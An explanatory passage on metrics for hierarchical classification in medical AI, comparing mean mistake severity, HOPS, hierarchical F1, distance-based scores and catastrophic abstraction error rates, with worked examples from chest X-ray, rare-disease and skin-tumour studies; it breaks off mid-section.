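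They therefore also reported the mean height over mistakes, which seemed to reveal a trade-off between how many mistakes a network makes and how severe they are. One of their test collections, iNaturalist, has 1,010 species in an eight-level biological tree. A network with standard training got 44.0% of the images wrong, with a mean height of 2.43 per mistake. At one setting, "soft labels", a training method that spreads part of the target over nearby classes, lowered the mean height to 2.10 but raised the error rate to 55.5%. Hierarchical cross-entropy, their other training method, showed a similar trade-off at its stronger settings.

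Karthik and colleagues objected that the lower mean was mostly an illusion. Suppose one model makes $m$ mistakes whose heights add up to $d_h$, and another makes the same mistakes plus $n$ more whose heights add up to $d_l$. Then

$$\frac{d_h + d_l}{m+n} \le \frac{d_h}{m} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \frac{d_l}{n} \le \frac{d_h}{m}$$

Adding mistakes that are milder than the current average always lowers the average. For P and Q, $d_h$ is 200, and $m$, $n$ and $d_l$ are all 100. The extra mistakes average 1.0, so they lower the average from 2.0 to 1.5.

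They plotted how many mistakes each method made at each height and found that the number of severe mistakes stayed about the same while the number of mild ones increased. The published iNaturalist figures support this. Per 10,000 images, standard training makes 4,404 mistakes and soft labels make 5,554. The mildest possible mistake has height 1, so the severity worth removing from each mistake is its height above 1. This excess totals about 6,300 for standard training and 6,100 for soft labels, a drop of only 3%, while the mean height per mistake fell by 14%.

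Karthik and colleagues went back to the mean over all cases. By that measure, no earlier method clearly beat standard training on the top prediction. (Their own proposal was to leave training alone and pick the label with the lowest expected severity at prediction time.)

Garg and colleagues accepted the criticism of the mean over mistakes but rejected its replacement, the mean over all cases. Each correct case adds a zero to that mean, so a model can improve its score by making fewer mistakes, whatever their severity. Model R, for example, has the best mean over all cases but makes the most cross-branch errors. Garg and colleagues also found that most classes in one standard photograph tree have no other class at height 1, so even the mildest mistakes there get high grades, and the differences between methods are tiny compared with those grades.

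They proposed reading the sum of the heights alongside the number of mistakes, and calling a method better only if the sum falls and the number of mistakes does not rise. This is a sensible test. On the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-100, a collection of 100 everyday classes, standard training made 2,227 mistakes with heights adding up to 5,243. Their training method made the same number of mistakes, but the sum fell to 4,993. Because the number of mistakes was equal, the comparison does not depend on how one weighs more mistakes against milder ones.

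Two models can match on both numbers and still differ in how many cross-branch errors they make. A fourth model, S, makes 100 errors, all at height 2. It has the same number of mistakes and the same sum of heights as P, so its accuracy and both means are also the same, but P makes 50 cross-branch errors and S makes none.

### Grading the whole ranking

Some systems show a doctor a ranked list of possibilities instead of a single answer. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed scoring such lists by the average height of the top $k$ labels, which ignores their order. If a model's top three labels for a fracture are fracture, osteopenia and nodule, the average is (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or 1.33, even if nodule comes first. The best possible list also scores 1.33, because no label other than osteopenia is closer to fracture than nodule is. Sani and Anand (2025), in *Hier-COS*, demonstrate the same insensitivity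 to order on CIFAR-100, where the best and worst orderings of the ideal top 20 labels both score 2.06.

They also criticise both means for depending on the shape of the tree. With standard training, the mean over mistakes is 2.33 on CIFAR-100 and 6.95 on a large subset of ImageNet, but the ImageNet tree is much deeper, so the mistakes there are not necessarily three times as bad.

Their alternative is the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score, or HOPS. It starts with the order in which an ideal model would rank the labels: the true label, then its nearest relatives, then more distant ones. Labels that are equally far from the truth share a rank. For a fracture in the example tree, the ranks are 0 for fracture, 1 for osteopenia and 2 for each of the three lung and pleural findings, so the ideal order is $z = [0, 1, 2, 2, 2]$. Writing out the ranks in the order that the model chose gives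 $\hat z$, and reversing the ideal order gives the worst case, $z^*$. Then

$$\text{HOPS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \eta_j\,|z_j - \hat z_j|}{\sum_j \eta_j\,|z_j - z^*_j|}$$

The weights $\eta_j$ make the top of the list count most. In this case they are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the first three places, and they shrink gradually after that.

Suppose a model ranks osteopenia first and fracture second, with the other three after them. Then $\hat z$ is $[1, 0, 2, 2, 2]$, and the numerator is 1 + 1/2, or 1.5. A model that ranks nodule first, fracture second and osteopenia third has $\hat z = [2, 0, 1, 2, 2]$ and a numerator of 2 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 2.75. The denominator is about 3, so HOPS is roughly 0.5 for the near miss and 0.1 for the cross-branch error. Because the formula uses ranks instead of heights, a finer label elsewhere in the tree does not inflate the grade, as it can when the grade is based on height.

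The shortened version, HOPS@k, looks only at the top $k$ places and is less useful on a small tree. HOPS@1 is the same as top-1 accuracy, so both models get 0. Both also get 0 on HOPS@2, because its worst case is fracture and osteopenia in reverse order, which the near-miss model produced, and the formula sets anything worse to 0. Their scores differ only from $k = 3$, where they are 0.4 and 0.

HOPS can also move a lot when the top answers hardly change. On CIFAR-100, standard training and Sani and Anand's training method both have an accuracy of 77.8%, and their means over mistakes are 2.33 and 2.21. Yet HOPS is 0.54 for standard training and 0.93 for their method, so nearly all of that gap comes from the order of labels further down the list. That order matters for a ranked list of diagnoses but much less for a system that reports only one finding.

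They present HOPS as a way to avoid weighing several conflicting metrics. On the ImageNet subset, their method has lower accuracy than its closest rival (72.2% against 73.7%) and a slightly worse mean over all cases, but a better mean over mistakes and a HOPS of 0.94 against 0.87. HOPS settles the comparison only because its weights already include a decision about how much each kind of mistake matters. For a medical classifier, clinicians should make that decision.

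### The histogram and what to report with it

The simplest way to avoid choosing weights is to publish a histogram of severities, showing the number of cases at each height. Garg and colleagues plot such histograms and also publish each model's accuracy at every level of the tree, which lets readers calculate the counts. If a model puts 97.12% of images in the right top-level branch, the other 2.88% are cross-branch errors. If 95.71% are also right one level down, another 1.41% first go wrong there, and so on.

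These are the counts per 10,000 CIFAR-100 images for three of their models. The soft labels use a strong setting, and the third column shows results for the method from *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*.

| Height of the mistake | Standard training | Soft labels | Hierarchy-aware features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest relatives) | 821 | 1,282 | 905 |
| 2 | 505 | 734 | 503 |
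| 3 | 472 | 638 | 465 |
| 4 | 141 | 180 | 125 |
| 5 (cross-branch) | 288 | 381 | 229 |
| All mistakes | 2,227 | 3,215 | 2,227 |
| Mean height over mistakes | 2.36 | 2.27 | 2.22 |

The means computed from these counts are within 0.06 of the published ones. Training with soft labels produces more mistakes than standard training at every height, including 93 more cross-branch errors, yet its mean over mistakes is better. The hierarchy-aware model makes the same number of mistakes as standard training, but more of them are at the top of the table and fewer at the bottom.

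Histograms also allow two models to be compared without choosing an exchange rate. The comparison uses the number of mistakes at or above each height. If none of one model's counts is higher than the other's, and at least one is lower, that model is better under any grading in which a greater height is worse. The hierarchy-aware model passes this test against standard training, and P passes it against Q. Neither P nor R passes against the other, because P makes more mistakes overall (100 against 60) but R makes more at height 3 (60 against 50). When neither model passes, a report should include both histograms and the number of near misses the team would accept to avoid one cross-branch error.

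The histogram should show counts out of all test cases, not shares of the mistakes. P and Q each make 50 cross-branch errors, but these are half of P's mistakes and only a quarter of Q's.

A team also should not report the cross-branch count alone. On iNaturalist, a model trained with soft labels at the same strong setting put 2.1% of images in the wrong top-level branch, compared with 2.5% for standard training, but it got the species wrong on 74.7% of images, compared with 36.4%.

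A team should report its definition of height, the height of the root and the total number of cases with the histogram. It can also include both means for comparison with older papers, as long as they come from the same version of the same tree. The cross-branch count needs a confidence interval because it is often small. P makes 50 cross-branch errors in 1,000 cases, a rate of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8% to 6.5%. R's rate of 6% is inside that interval, so a test set of this size may be too small to show which of the two makes severe mistakes more often.

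## Giving partial credit with hierarchical precision, recall and F1

A histogram of severities separates near misses from cross-branch errors, but people comparing models usually want a single number. The usual compromise is a version of F1 that gives a wrong label partial credit when it is near the true one in the taxonomy. There is no standard version. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) found several in use and none widely adopted. *Hierarchical confusion matrix for classification performance evaluation* (2023) still described a lack of consensus, although hierarchical precision, recall and F-score appeared most often in recent studies.

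### Adding the ancestors

Kiritchenko and Famili proposed the common version in 2005, for sorting genes by function, and Schaper and colleagues use it under the name Hierarchical Overlap Score. It takes three steps:

1. Add to each true label all of its ancestors in the tree.
2. Do the same for each predicted label.
3. Compute ordinary precision, recall and F1 on the two enlarged sets.

In the example tree, fracture becomes the set {fracture, skeletal abnormalities, thoracic structural abnormalities}, and osteopenia becomes {osteopenia, skeletal abnormalities, thoracic structural abnormalities}. These sets share two of their three members, so a model that calls a fracture osteopenia gets a hierarchical precision, recall and F1 of 2/3, while its flat F1 is 0. Nodule becomes {nodule, pulmonary patterns, pulmonary and pleural diseases}, which shares nothing with the fracture set, so calling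 a fracture a nodule scores 0 on both the hierarchical measures and flat F1.

These figures leave out the root. Every label has the root as an ancestor, so counting it gives every answer one free match.

| Mistake | Flat F1 | Hierarchical F1, root left out | Hierarchical F1, root counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture called osteopenia | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Nodule called pleural effusion | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
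| Fracture called nodule | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Papers differ on whether to count the root. Lim and colleagues leave it out, while Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, count it. In a tree like this one, where every finding is three edges below the root, the choice never changes which of two models scores higher. But if the root counts, a model that puts every image in the wrong branch gets 0.25 instead of 0.

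With one label per image, the credit in this tree is 1 − h/3, where h is the height of the mistake. The average credit is therefore 1 minus a third of the mean height over all cases, and like the mean height, it counts three near misses the same as one cross-branch error.

### Answers that are right but vague

Hierarchical precision and recall can distinguish a vague answer from a wrong one when height does not. Suppose the X-ray shows a fracture and the model predicts "skeletal abnormalities". By height, this answer gets a grade of 1, the same as "osteopenia". But the vague answer is correct but incomplete, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, whereas "osteopenia" gets 2/3 for both.

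Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used this property to test models that describe photographs in free text, where "conifer" is a reasonable answer for a Norway spruce. For one node per image, with $\text{anc}(v)$ meaning node $v$ plus all its ancestors, their scores are

$$hP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|\text{anc}(\text{pred}_n) \cap \text{anc}(\text{true}_n)|}{|\text{anc}(\text{pred}_n)|}, \qquad hR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|\text{anc}(\text{pred}_n) \cap \text{anc}(\text{true}_n)|}{|\text{anc}(\text{true}_n)|}$$

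and hierarchical F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In one of their examples, the answer "a mode of transport" for a train has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75.

The study compared eight models on 6,000 wildlife photographs. LLaVA came last on exact matches but did well on hierarchical precision and F1, because its answers were often general and seldom wrong. GPT-4 led on every other measure but not on those two, because its answers were more specific and more often wrong. Newer models have long replaced all eight, but the pattern would recur with any models that differ in how specific their answers are.

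A model that answers "skeletal abnormalities" for each of ten fractures has a hierarchical F1 of 0.8, while Classifier B, which names seven of the ten fractures and calls the other three nodules, has an average of 0.7. It is not obvious that the vaguer model is more useful in medicine. A radiologist who will look at the bones anyway may prefer it, but a program that moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue needs the label "fracture". Publishing precision and recall separately helps, but a model can get high precision just by giving vague answers. If the root counts, the answer "chest X-ray finding" has a precision of 1 on every X-ray.

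Free-text answers also have to be mapped to nodes in the tree before they can be scored. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues checked 416 answers by hand and found that their best automatic method put 47.1% of them on exactly the right node. Most of the misplaced answers were close to the right node (the hierarchical F1 between the automatic and manual placements was 0.80), but mapping errors may still account for some of the difference between two models' scores.

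### Scoring by distance

The main alternative to counting shared ancestors is to measure the path between labels. Kosmopoulos and colleagues write the cost of predicting label $i$ when the true label is $j$ as

$$\kappa_{ij} = \sum_{e \in E(i,j)} w_e$$

where $E(i,j)$ is the set of edges on the path between the two labels and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. If every edge weighs 1, the cost is the path length, so osteopenia for fracture costs 2 and nodule for fracture costs 6. Some versions give edges near the root more weight.

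When a case has several labels, the evaluator also has to decide which predicted label to compare with which true one. Kosmopoulos and colleagues choose the pairs that minimize the total penalty, subject to a limit on how many partners each label may have. They pair any label that has no sensible partner with a "default" class at a fixed penalty, so that a predicted label unrelated to the patient's condition doesn't have to match a true one.

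Schaper and colleagues base their second score, the Hierarchical Distance Score, on this work. They describe it in words, as an F1 with partial credit that shrinks as the path gets longer, and print no formula. One simple way to write such a score, if each label may have at most one partner, is

$$F_{\text{dist}} = \frac{2\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(1 - \kappa_{ij}/\kappa_{\max}\right)}{M + N}$$

where $M$ is the number of predicted labels, $N$ is the number of true labels and $\kappa_{\max}$ is the longest path in the tree, which is 6 here. If only exact matches earned credit, this would be ordinary F1. For a single true label and a single predicted one, it gives 2/3 for osteopenia and 0 for nodule when the truth is fracture, the same as the ancestor method.

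The two methods give different scores once there are several labels. Suppose an X-ray shows a nodule and a pleural effusion, and a model reports both plus one false finding. The table compares a false finding from the correct branch with one from the wrong branch. In the last column, several predicted labels may be matched to the same true label. Precision is the average credit over the predicted labels, and recall is the average credit over the true labels.

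| False finding | Flat F1 | Ancestor overlap | Distance, one partner each | Distance, partners shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflated lung | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Fracture | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the ancestor method, hyperinflated lung adds only one new node to the predicted set because its ancestors are already there, while fracture adds three. The one-partner distance score gives neither false finding any credit, because both true labels already have exact matches. If labels may share a partner, hyperinflated lung pairs with nodule and gets 2/3 of a point, while fracture is too far from both true labels to get any.

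A paper that reports a "distance-based F1" should also give the pairing rule and the penalty for an unpaired label, because the name alone doesn't fully describe the score. Overlap-based and distance-based scores also aren't on a common scale. In the chest X-ray tests by Schaper and colleagues, the best model scored 43% with the overlap method and 21% with the distance method.

### H-DDx and the model that rose 18 places

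Lim and colleagues applied the ancestor method to language models in H-DDx, published in October 2025. They gave 22 models the details of 730 patients from DDXPlus, a synthetic dataset of more than 1.3 million records covering 49 diseases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses per patient. The reference answer is also a list, the differential diagnosis, which contains the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

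A text-similarity model found the 15 ICD-10 names closest to each free-text answer, and GPT-4o chose one of them to give the answer its code. On the 101 hand-coded diagnoses, always picking the closest name was right 71.3% of the time, and adding GPT-4o raised this to 93.1%.

According to the paper's main text, all the remaining errors had the right parent code, but its appendix contradicts this. Clinicians had coded "transient fatigue" as a symptom (R53.83), and the pipeline coded it as heat fatigue (T67.6), which is in the chapter on injuries and poisoning. So at least one of the 101 mappings created a cross-chapter error that no model had made. That hardly affects an average, but it could noticeably change a count of severe errors if those are rare.

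Lim and colleagues then add the ancestors of every code up to its chapter. If $R_i$ is the enlarged reference list for patient $i$ and $P_i$ is the model's enlarged list, precision (HDP) and recall (HDR) are averages over the patients:

$$\text{HDP} = \operatorname{mean}_i \frac{|P_i \cap R_i|}{|P_i|}, \qquad \text{HDR} = \operatorname{mean}_i \frac{|P_i \cap R_i|}{|R_i|}$$

The final score, HDF1, is the harmonic mean of these two averages.

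The paper compares HDF1 with top-5 accuracy. To measure top-5 accuracy, GPT-4o judged whether the patient's actual disease was among the model's five answers. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both metrics. MediPhi, a small model that Microsoft adapted for medicine, came 20th on top-5 accuracy (0.666) and second on HDF1 (0.353). The paper concludes that flat metrics undervalue specialised medical models.

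All 22 models are now well out of date, so their ranks are useful only as evidence about the metric, and should be read with care. The HDF1 scores of the models in 7th and 20th place differ by 0.020, so a small gain can move a model many places, and the results table has no confidence intervals. The two measures also differ in more than partial credit. Top-5 accuracy depends on whether the model lists one disease, while HDF1 compares the model's whole list with the whole reference list. A model could therefore rise from 20th to second by writing better lists, even if it gained nothing from nearness in the taxonomy.

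### The bronchiectasis case

Lim and colleagues illustrate their point with a 48-year-old woman who has cystic fibrosis and rheumatoid arthritis. The correct diagnosis is bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways). The reference diagnoses are bronchiectasis, bronchitis, lung cancer, tuberculosis and acute pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). GPT-4o's answer included bronchiectasis and scored 0.2069, while MediPhi's answer left it out and scored 0.5714.

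The codes in the paper are enough to reproduce both scores. The reference list grows to 13 nodes once the ancestors are in.

| | GPT-4o | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses listed | Bronchiectasis, pulmonary haemorrhage, COPD (chronic obstructive lung disease), pulmonary embolism, infectious pneumonia | Pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis, pulmonary embolism, lung cancer |
| Nodes after adding ancestors | 16 | 15 |
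| Nodes shared with the reference list | 3 | 8 |
| HDF1 | 6/29 = 0.207 | 16/28 = 0.571 |
| Flat F1, matching diseases by name | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| HDF1 if bronchiectasis is the only true answer | 6/19 = 0.316 | 4/18 = 0.222 |

MediPhi scored higher than GPT-4o because it named three of the five reference diagnoses and GPT-4o named one. Flat F1 on the same lists shows the same gap. The paper instead attributes MediPhi's higher score to pneumonia and bronchitis being in the same ICD-10 chapter as bronchiectasis, but each model shares exactly three nodes in that chapter with the reference list. MediPhi's other five shared nodes come from tuberculosis and lung cancer, which are in other chapters.

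The ranking depends on the target. In the last row, the only true answer is the disease the woman has, and the same metric puts GPT-4o ahead. Both targets are reasonable. A doctor who wants a list of things to rule out may well prefer MediPhi's, since it includes tuberculosis and cancer. But this case is evidence for scoring the whole list, and provides very little evidence about partial credit.

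The score also depends on how detailed the codes are. The pipeline coded MediPhi's "lung cancer" as C34.90, two levels below the reference code C34, so both extra nodes count as false positives. If the pipeline had coded the same answer as C34, the score would have been 0.615.

A second case in the paper better supports partial credit. A 62-year-old woman with osteoporosis has a spontaneous rib fracture, coded S22.9. MedGemma, Google's medical model, answered "rib fracture", coded S22.3, and the top-5 judge marked its list as a miss. HDF1 gave the answer credit for the category, section and chapter that the two codes share. MedGemma's list scored 0.50, while the list from the general model it is based on scored 0.19 and named no fracture.

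### Fixed credits for skin tumours

In *Melan-Dx*, Yao and colleagues chose the credits by hand for a three-level tree of melanocytic tumours. An exact answer earns 1.0, an answer correct only to the second level earns 0.5, and one correct only at the top level earns 0.25. An answer in the wrong top-level class must earn 0, because one untrained model averaged 0.048, which is less than the smallest of these credits.

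The ancestor method would give credits of 2/3 and 1/3 in place of the hand-set 0.5 and 0.25. With the hand-set credits, two of the mildest mistakes lose as much credit as one of the worst, while under the ancestor method it would take three. Yao and colleagues say their scheme better reflects clinical consequences, but they don't derive the credits from those consequences.

They tested their method with four existing image models on 40 kinds of tumour. The last column below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two. Every mistake within the right top-level class gets at least 0.25 credit, so the total partial credit limits how many of these mistakes there can be. The rest must be in the wrong top-level class.

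| Image model used with Melan-Dx | Top-1 accuracy | Hierarchical accuracy | Images in the wrong top-level class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | 0.598 | 0.636 | at least 25% |
| PathGen | 0.648 | 0.690 | at least 18% |
| CONCH | 0.602 | 0.647 | at least 22% |
| MUSK | 0.699 | 0.729 | at least 18% |

Both scores rank the four models in the same order. The best model got 30% of its answers wrong, and at least six in ten of those were in the wrong top-level class. A reader could not tell this from its hierarchical accuracy of 0.729 alone.

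The paper's baseline always predicts the most common diagnosis, low-sun-damage melanoma. This is right for 24% of the images, but the baseline scores 0.319 because roughly another 31% belong to the same top-level class and earn 0.25 each. Many of those images show ordinary or atypical moles, so this scheme gives a quarter of full credit for calling a harmless mole a melanoma.

### How far off rare-disease errors are

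Partial credit matters most when wrong answers tend to be close to the right one, but for rare diseases most are not. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) grades the wrong first answers of two systems on rare genetic diseases. One is a retrieval program that compares a patient's signs with 8,553 catalogued diseases, answers when its confidence is high and defers the other cases to someone else. The other is a small language model, tested on the rarest diseases.

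In this grading, a wrong answer is "same test" if the predicted and true diseases share a causative gene or are forms of the same disorder in the Orphanet catalogue of rare diseases. It is "same category" if they share only a three-character ICD-10 category, and "unrelated" if none of these applies.

| Grade of the wrong answer | Retrieval, confident (58 errors) | Retrieval, deferred (1,276 errors) | Language model (923 errors) |
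|---|---|---|---|
| Same test | 25.9% | 10.0% | 7.2% |
| Same ICD-10 category | 0.0% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Unrelated | 70.7% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| Not measurable | 3.4% | 4.3% | 0.8% |

"Unrelated" errors include diseases in the right chapter but the wrong category, so the share of errors that cross chapters is probably lower than these figures. The first column covers only 58 errors, and the study claims that confident mistakes tend to be closer to the correct disease, but not by how much.

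The study also found a problem that affects any score built on ICD-10. Many rare syndromes sit in leftover categories such as Q87, "other specified congenital malformation syndromes", and two diseases can share one of these while having little in common. The study did not count these as matches. Counting them would have moved 137 of the deferred errors from "unrelated" to "same category" and cut the unrelated share from 82.5% to about 72%. HDF1 has no such filter, so it would give them credit.

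A more recent paper, *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), uses ICD-10 chapters directly in grouping errors. The researchers trained a small language model on the written reasoning of a larger one, and their best version was right on 19.6% of 2,000 cases. Two of their error groups are wrong answers in the right chapter and wrong answers in a different chapter.

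The size of the second group is not the rate of cross-chapter errors, though, because Singh and colleagues first remove wrong answers whose names are similar in meaning to the true disease (a text-similarity score above 0.5), regardless of chapter. A cross-chapter error can therefore be counted as a near miss. Singh and colleagues also report that in a substantial fraction of the wrong answers, at least one of the two diseases has no ICD-10 code, and so no chapter to compare.

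An evaluator has to decide how to handle such cases before computing partial credit. *One Score, Two Decisions* keeps its unmeasurable errors in a separate group because calling them unrelated "would manufacture harm". That seems right, as long as the evaluator reports the group's size next to the score.

### What a rising score can hide

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a model on 1,000 X-rays with one finding each. The old version makes 40 mistakes, all of them fractures called osteopenia. The new version makes 13 mistakes, all of them fractures called nodules. With the root left out, the model loses a third of a point for each near miss and a whole point for each cross-branch error. The hierarchical F1 averaged over the cases rises from 0.9867 to 0.9870, while the number of cross-branch errors goes from 0 to 13. Flat accuracy rises more, from 0.960 to 0.987, so partial credit narrows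 the gap between the two versions but doesn't reverse it.

The hospital might still prefer the new version, if 40 missed fractures are worse than 13 fractures mistaken for nodules. But it can't decide this from a score that already weights the two errors three to one.

An average can similarly hide a decline in one area of medicine. Lim and colleagues compared MediPhi with Phi-3.5-mini, the general model it came from. On a scale of 0 to 100, overall HDF1 rose from 31.9 for Phi-3.5-mini to 35.3 for MediPhi. The score rose from 37.7 to 43.4 for respiratory diseases but fell from 11.5 to 8.0 for infectious diseases.

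When each image has one label and every label is at the same depth, hierarchical F1 without the root is exactly the average of the model's accuracy at each level of the tree. Publishing the three accuracies instead of their average fixes the problem and takes no extra work. The old version's accuracy is 100% at the top and middle levels and 96% for the exact finding, while the new version's is 98.7% at all three levels. Lim and colleagues also chart their scores by level, and typical HDF1 falls from about 60% for chapters to between 10% and 20% for the most detailed codes. But when the model predicts a whole list of diagnoses, the chapter score is itself an average of partly right answers, so we can't tell from a score of 60% how many patients got a list that was entirely in the wrong chapters.

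## Counting catastrophic abstraction errors when a case has several labels

Under the definition that Schaper and colleagues published in January 2026, a case is a catastrophic abstraction error (CAE) if all its true labels lie in one subtree, all its predicted labels lie in another, and the two subtrees meet only at the root. The CAE rate is the share of test cases that meet this definition. It shows how often everything the model reported is in the wrong part of the tree, which an average hides.

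With one true label and one predicted label, a CAE is simply a cross-branch error. But chest X-rays often show several findings and models often report several, so the definition compares two sets. The easiest way to apply it is to look only at top-level branches. Let $B_T$ be the branches that contain at least one true label, and $B_P$ the branches that contain at least one predicted label. A case is a CAE if the two have no branch in common:

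$$B_P \cap B_T = \varnothing$$

Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture and nothing else. In the example tree, five possible predictions give these results:

| Predicted labels | Is the case a CAE? | Cross-branch false labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule | Yes | 1 |
| Osteopenia | No | 0 |
| Fracture and nodule | No | 1 |
| All five findings | No | 3 |
| Nothing | Depends on a further rule | 0 |

### Whole cases or single labels

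The middle column shows whether the case as a whole contains an error, and the last column shows the number of false labels whose branch contains no true label. The columns differ when the model correctly reports a fracture but also reports a false nodule. The case-level method counts no error because the predicted and true labels both include the skeletal branch, while the label-level method counts one.

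The paper's wording supports the case-level reading. The definition refers to label sets, and Schaper and colleagues write that lowering the decision threshold makes a CAE less likely because the model is then more likely to report a label from the correct branch. This holds only if CAEs are counted by case, since a lower threshold adds labels and so can never reduce the number of cross-branch false labels.

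Other passages are less precise, such as the abstract's description of CAEs as capturing "cross-branch mistakes". The paper also contrasts CAEs with F1's equal weighting of false positives, which seems closer to a count of labels. The two readings agree in the paper's main example, which has one true label and one predicted label. A team that wants to reproduce the rates should check the paper's linked code repository for details that the text leaves open.

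One such detail matters in a tree with more than two branches, like theirs. Suppose devices have their own branch, the truth is a fracture, and the model reports a nodule and a pacemaker. The formula above counts this case as a CAE, although on a strict reading it does not fit the definition, because the predicted labels do not lie in one subtree. But it would be odd to excuse a model because it was wrong in two ways.

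The counting method can change which model looks better. Suppose two models each label 100 X-rays of fractures. The first reports "fracture" and "nodule" on every image. The second reports only "fracture" on 95 images and only "nodule" on the other five. The first model has a CAE rate of 0% and 100 cross-branch false labels, while the second has a CAE rate of 5% and five cross-branch false labels.

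### What the case-level rate leaves out

Reporting every label gives a CAE rate of 0, as long as every case has at least one true label. Adding a label can remove a CAE but never create one, because $B_P$ can only grow. The rate therefore does not penalize false alarms once the model has predicted a label in a correct branch. If the model correctly reports a broken rib but also falsely reports a lung nodule, the hospital may order a follow-up scan for cancer, but the CAE rate does not change.

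It also doesn't count findings the model missed in other branches. If an X-ray shows a fracture and a nodule and the model reports only the fracture, the case is not a CAE, even though the nodule may be the more important finding.

A model cannot make a CAE on a patient with disease in every branch unless it reports nothing. If an X-ray shows a fracture and a nodule and the model reports only a pleural effusion, it has missed both findings and invented a third, but the case doesn't count because effusion shares a branch with nodule. Such errors go uncounted most often in the sickest patients. If findings fell into three equally common branches at random, 62% of patients with five findings would have one in every branch. The CAE rate is therefore worth publishing separately for cases with one true label, two, and more.

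### When the model reports nothing

When a model predicts no labels for an abnormal image, its prediction shares no branch with the true labels, so the formula, taken literally, counts it as a CAE. Many evaluators would disagree, since missing a fracture is a different mistake from calling it a nodule.

Suppose a model reads 100 abnormal X-rays. It reports at least one finding from a correct branch on 65, only findings from wrong branches on 5, and nothing on 30. The CAE rate is 35% if reporting nothing counts as a CAE and 5% if it does not. If the evaluator excludes the 30 X-rays with no reported findings, the rate is 5 out of 70, or 7.1%.

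Schaper and colleagues don't say whether predicting no labels counts as a CAE, but their claim that the CAE rate changes monotonically with the threshold offers a clue. For the fracture image in their opening figure, the model would predict no labels at a threshold of 0.7, makes a CAE at 0.5, and no longer makes one at 0.15. If predicting no labels isn't a CAE, lowering the threshold creates the error and then removes it. The claim therefore holds only if predicting no labels counts as a CAE, or if the thresholds are never high enough for that to happen.

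The safest choice is to leave silent cases out of the CAE rate and report their number next to it. Normal studies raise a similar problem because their true set is empty, so they also need a rule, like one of the three options for "no finding" described earlier.

### How often a guess would be catastrophic

A CAE rate means little without knowing what a model would get by guessing. Suppose every case has one true label and the model reports one label without looking at the image. If $p_b$ is the share of true labels in branch $b$ and $q_b$ is the share of the model's predictions there, the chance rate is

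$$\text{chance rate} = 1 - \sum_b p_b\,q_b$$

In the 342-image test set from the F1 comparison, 23 images (6.7%) show skeletal findings and 319 (93.3%) show lung or pleural findings. A model that guesses the two branches in these proportions has a chance CAE rate of 12.5%, and one that guesses each branch half the time has a rate of 50%. A model that always answers "pleural effusion" gets 6.7%, so a CAE rate of 7% on this test set would be worse than giving that answer for every patient.

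Dividing the observed rate by the chance rate corrects for this. One minus that ratio is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, computed on branches instead of labels. But a lopsided test set also makes kappa unstable, so the raw counts by branch should be reported alongside it.

When a case has several labels, the rate of catastrophic errors expected by chance depends heavily on how many labels the model reports. The next table assumes three equally common branches and labels that fall into them at random.

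| True labels per case | 1 reported | 2 reported | 5 reported | 10 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 44% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 44% | 22% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 13% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

A model can thus get a CAE rate below 1% by reporting ten random labels on each image.

### Five models on PadChest-GR

Schaper and colleagues tested five vision-language models on chest X-rays from PadChest-GR without training them on the task. CLIP is a general model, and the other four are medical versions. For each model, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on a separate validation set. They also tried thresholds that cap the CAE rate, which the section on decision rules covers. All figures are percentages.

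| Model | Macro F1 (95% interval) | Overlap score | Distance score | CAE rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 22.35 (20.23–24.26) | 43.23 | 21.49 | 19.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | 15.36 (13.23–17.52) | 40.30 | 8.71 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | 11.51 (10.24–12.83) | 33.27 | 3.43 | 0.5 |
| PubMedCLIP | 9.68 (8.49–10.82) | 37.64 | 2.48 | 1.5 |
| MedCLIP | 14.04 (13.41–14.69) | 24.52 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

MedSigLIP has the best F1 and the best hierarchical scores, but also the most CAEs. Schaper and colleagues conclude that the strongest models align poorly with medical taxonomies, and that accuracy trades off against avoiding catastrophic errors.

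The overlap score and the CAE rate rank the five models in opposite orders. Both use the same tree and are meant to penalize predictions in the wrong branch, so the models must differ in something other than where their predictions fall. The trade-off with F1 is also less clear than the paper suggests. MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP have similar F1 scores, with overlapping intervals, but BiomedCLIP's CAE rate is 58 times as high.

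The paper gives no confidence intervals for the CAE rates, and the lowest rates rest on very few cases. If the test set is the dataset's own 20% split, it has about 911 studies, so MedCLIP's 0.2% is two studies and CLIP's 0.5% is five. These counts are too small to rank the two models, since the 95% interval for two studies out of 911 runs from about 0.06% to 0.8%. MedSigLIP's 19.5% also depends on how the calculation treats normal studies. If they are in the denominator but can never be CAEs, the rate among abnormal studies is about 29%.

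### Do the low rates come from reporting too much?

The most likely explanation for the three low rates is that those models report many labels on each image. This is an inference from several pieces of evidence, because the paper doesn't publish how many labels each model predicted.

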